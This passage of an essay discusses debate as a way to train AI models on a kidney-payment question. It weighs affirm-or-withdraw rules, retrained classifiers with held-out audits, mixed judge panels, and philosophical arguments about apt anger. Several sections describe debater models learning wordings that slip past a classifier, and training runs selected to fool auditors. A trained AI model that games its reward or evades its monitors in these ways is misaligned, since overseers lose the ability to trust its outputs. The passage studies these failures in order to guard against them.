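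Even with a model judge, one changed verdict is weak evidence about a speech. In the invented example, the judge's inconsistency could explain 16 of the 40 changes. To use U as a penalty, a trainer would need many rulings on each speech, and each ruling would take two or three times the usual compute. Running the comparison periodically on a sample is more practical, and would help show whether a penalty that takes less compute is working.

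### Making the debater affirm or withdraw

The opponent could also ask the debater, "Are you claiming that supporters of payment prey on the poor?" Under an affirm-or-withdraw rule, the debater has to answer yes or no. If it says yes, it has made an open accusation and must give grounds for it. If it says no, the judge must disregard the suggestion. Any other answer, such as "I merely raised a question", counts as no.

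The rule removes much of the protection that insinuation gives a speaker. The debater has to affirm the accusation or withdraw it, so the opponent no longer takes the blame for putting it into words. The same question works on clinical wording ("Are you claiming that some authority has ruled payment out?") and on an overt dog whistle ("Are you claiming that our bodies belong to God?"). It can even expose selective emphasis ("Are you claiming that these three donors are typical?"). The rule does little about covert dog whistles, which make no claim that anyone could withdraw, although naming one may weaken its effect on some judges.

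Opponents would also abuse the rule by asking questions that insinuate, such as "Are you claiming that patients should die waiting?" The trainer could require each question to quote the words it is about, and could allow only two or three per debate. One of them must come after the final speech, or debaters would learn to save their insinuations for the end. These exchanges take up words that the debaters could have used to discuss transplants and coercion.

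A judge should also be able to disregard a suggestion that the debater has withdrawn. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested this by adding a second remark that cancelled the implication of the first. They counted a success when the model had accepted the implied belief and then became less confident in it. On real conversations, the best model succeeded 40% of the time and people 72%. GPT-5.4 kept its view 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but succeeded only 32% of the time when it should have changed its view.

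Those figures understate how well the judges would do here, because they count a model as failing if it never noticed the implication, and an insinuation that a judge doesn't notice may do no harm. When the researchers counted only whether confidence fell after the cancelling remark, the best model reached 84% and people 92%. But any fall counted as a success, so a judge could pass the test and still mostly believe the implication. Outright denials ("I'm not saying that...") worked better than indirect ones, though not every time. This favours a rule that requires an outright denial.

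Elasky and colleagues give two reasons not to expect too much from extra exchanges. In preliminary runs on programming problems, letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference. In the pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged. But those were puzzles that the judge could check for itself, and no debater was withdrawing a claim.

Their transcripts also show that a judge that merely records objections can largely stop checking for itself. One such judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts they reviewed when it heard only from the model proposing the answer, but in only 16–31% after a critic had spoken. Such a judge might record that the debater withdrew its accusation and still vote as if it hadn't. Combining the rule with restatement may help, since the restater can delete withdrawn claims from the list before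 the judge sees it.

### Retraining the classifier and auditing it

A trainer who prefers to keep a classifier can update it as the debater's language changes. People read recent speeches and mark those that convey an undefended claim, and the classifier learns from their labels. The debater then trains against the updated classifier until it finds wordings that the classifier misses, and the trainer repeats the process. Retraining catches wordings that readers have already noticed, so the classifier is always somewhat behind the debater's current language.

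To measure how far the classifier lags behind the debaters, a separate group of readers should audit a random sample of speeches whose labels are never used in training. Suppose they read 300 speeches and find an undefended claim in 45 of them (15%, with a margin of error of 4 points), while the classifier flags only 6 (2%). The classifier's low rate would then be a sign of evasion. If the readers find 27 such speeches (9%) in a new sample of 300 after the next round of training, the penalty is having some effect, regardless of the classifier's score.

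The audit stays useful only if it doesn't become another target. A trainer who runs ten versions of the training and keeps the one with the best audit has started to select for speeches that fool the readers. Fresh readers and a limit on the number of audits would slow this down, but would require considerable reading time.

Readers may also disagree about what a speech conveys. The nearest evidence comes from Priest, in which two model auditors checked restyled complaints for altered facts. They gave the same answer for 84.5% of the complaints, but their kappa was only 0.16, because most complaints had no alterations and the two rarely flagged the same ones. Yet each auditor caught at least 98% of the changes that Priest planted to test them. Planting a few blatant insinuations in the audit would therefore show whether readers are paying attention, but not whether they can agree on subtle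 ones.

### Who should judge

Some judges may be harder to sway by any of these means. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, is the most direct comparison of people and models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific developments such as supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after the debate.

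The experiment had five versions, with 507 participants in total. In each version, about half began with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one, so that debate could correct people or mislead them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3 | 57.6 |
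| Groups of people, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. People improved the most, but they were still less accurate after the debate than most of the models were before it. The models probably had little left to learn because their training data already covered the facts. Neither people nor models have this advantage on the question of whether to pay kidney donors.

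In another part of the study, which is closer to a question of value, the researchers told the model judges to hold a particular belief about the topic but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. Among judges with a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. A judge with a firm view about the sanctity of the body might likewise become firmer after hearing both sides. However, the judges were told both to hold a belief and to be open to revising it, so some may simply have been acting out the belief they were assigned.

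Discussion helped only when the judges were different from one another. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1% after deliberating, a drop that could be due to chance, while panels of seven assorted models with different personas rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of three copies, a lone judge gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Such conformity would be especially harmful when an option is taboo, because the lone judge may be the only one still weighing it.

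This suggests using varied judges who vote separately. People gained nothing further from discussing the debate after reading it, although the study didn't test separate voting with a mixture of models. The drawback of a varied panel is that overt dog whistles are useful when the audience is divided. Concealing who the judges are would make it harder to tailor coded language to them, and the debaters in this study didn't know what their judges believed. But a debater that trains for long enough against the same judges will learn what they like without being given a description of them.

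Judges might also do better with a checklist. Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote, as some researchers have recommended for courts. All of these results concern questions of fact, so they show which judges find the truth more often, but not which would weigh a taboo option fairly.

### The case for leaving outrage alone

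Some philosophers would say that a penalty on outrage is a mistake to begin with. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be apt, meaning that it fits a real moral violation, even when it does no good. She is replying to critics of anger such as Glen Pettigrove, who thinks it damages our ability to reason, and Martha Nussbaum, who thinks it drives away allies and makes conflicts worse. An interview with the same title, by Srinivasan and Law (2025), begins with the 1965 debate between James Baldwin and William F. Buckley at the Cambridge Union. In a debate like that one, about racial injustice, a penalty on outrage would tend to fall on the side that had suffered the injustice.

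Hildebrand and Jackson describe a dilemma for people with a grievance, who may have to choose between anger that fits the injustice and calm that might help correct it. An outrage penalty would build this choice into the reward by penalizing anger even when it fits. Myisha Cherry's *Political Anger* (2022) adds that advice to moderate or give up anger imposes its own burdens and injustices. Rules of civility are easy to follow for people who have lost nothing or who learned early how to complain politely.

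Priest's study suggests roughly how large this burden is when models make the decisions. Complaints written in more educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, and much of the difference in GPT-4o-mini's decisions was associated with vocabulary, grammar and politeness. In the final test, no gap in the rate of receiving money exceeded half a percentage point. An outrage penalty could make such gaps much larger because it would deliberately penalize tone.

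One reply is that a debater has no grievance, because it argues the side it was given and would be just as indignant on the other. Fakhoury's *Oppositional Anger* attributes to Srinivasan the view that counterproductive anger is apt only if the person's own reason for it matches the fact that justifies it. A debater produces outraged wording because such wording has won before, and that reason is a poor match for the fact that would justify the anger, such as the suffering of a coerced donor. Fakhoury rejects this condition. Even without it, though, apt anger has to respond to an actual wrong, and the debater would write the same speech if there weren't one.

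This reply doesn't cover the people a debater speaks for. Suppose the debater quotes a donor who is furious at the relatives who made him sell. Paytas (2022) points out that although anger can impair decisions, it can also convey how serious a harm was, so the donor's fury is evidence. A style classifier would penalise the quotation like any other heated passage, and the debater would learn to paraphrase the donor or leave him out. A penalty on undefended claims would allow the quotation as long as the debater says what it is supposed to show.

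Another objection is that some options should be unthinkable. If the question were whether to take kidneys from prisoners without their consent, a judge who carefully counted the extra transplants would already seem to have gone wrong. People thought the same of Tetlock's hospital director when he took his time deciding. A procedure that requires judges to weigh everything also treats every proposal as worth considering, which helps the worst proposals most.

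A debater can still argue for an absolute ban, as long as it states the grounds. It might say, "Nobody is safe in a country where the state may cut people open for the benefit of others. If we allow it whenever the numbers look good enough, we have already given up the protection, so the ban shouldn't depend on the numbers." This is an argument against weighing harms and benefits, and the judge can evaluate it. A judge who accepts it will stop counting transplants for a stated reason. The debater can affirm every claim under questioning, and can express as much anger as it likes.

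Discussing Srinivasan's argument, *Haters gonna hate* (Bertram, 2019) points out that we need an independent account of what makes an act wrong to tell whether anger is an apt response to it. This supports the reply, because anyone who has such an account can put it in the speech.

The requirement is harder on people who soon reach a belief they can't justify further. Someone who believes that the human body is sacred may have no more basic reason to offer, and a rule that demanded one would favour judges and debaters who think in terms of consequences. The rule should therefore require debaters to state their grounds openly, not to prove them. "Our bodies belong to God, so nobody may sell a kidney" states a claim and a ground, and the opponent can dispute both. It would persuade fewer secular judges than "We are stewards, not owners, of our bodies," but they would know which claim they were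 voting on and what it rested on.
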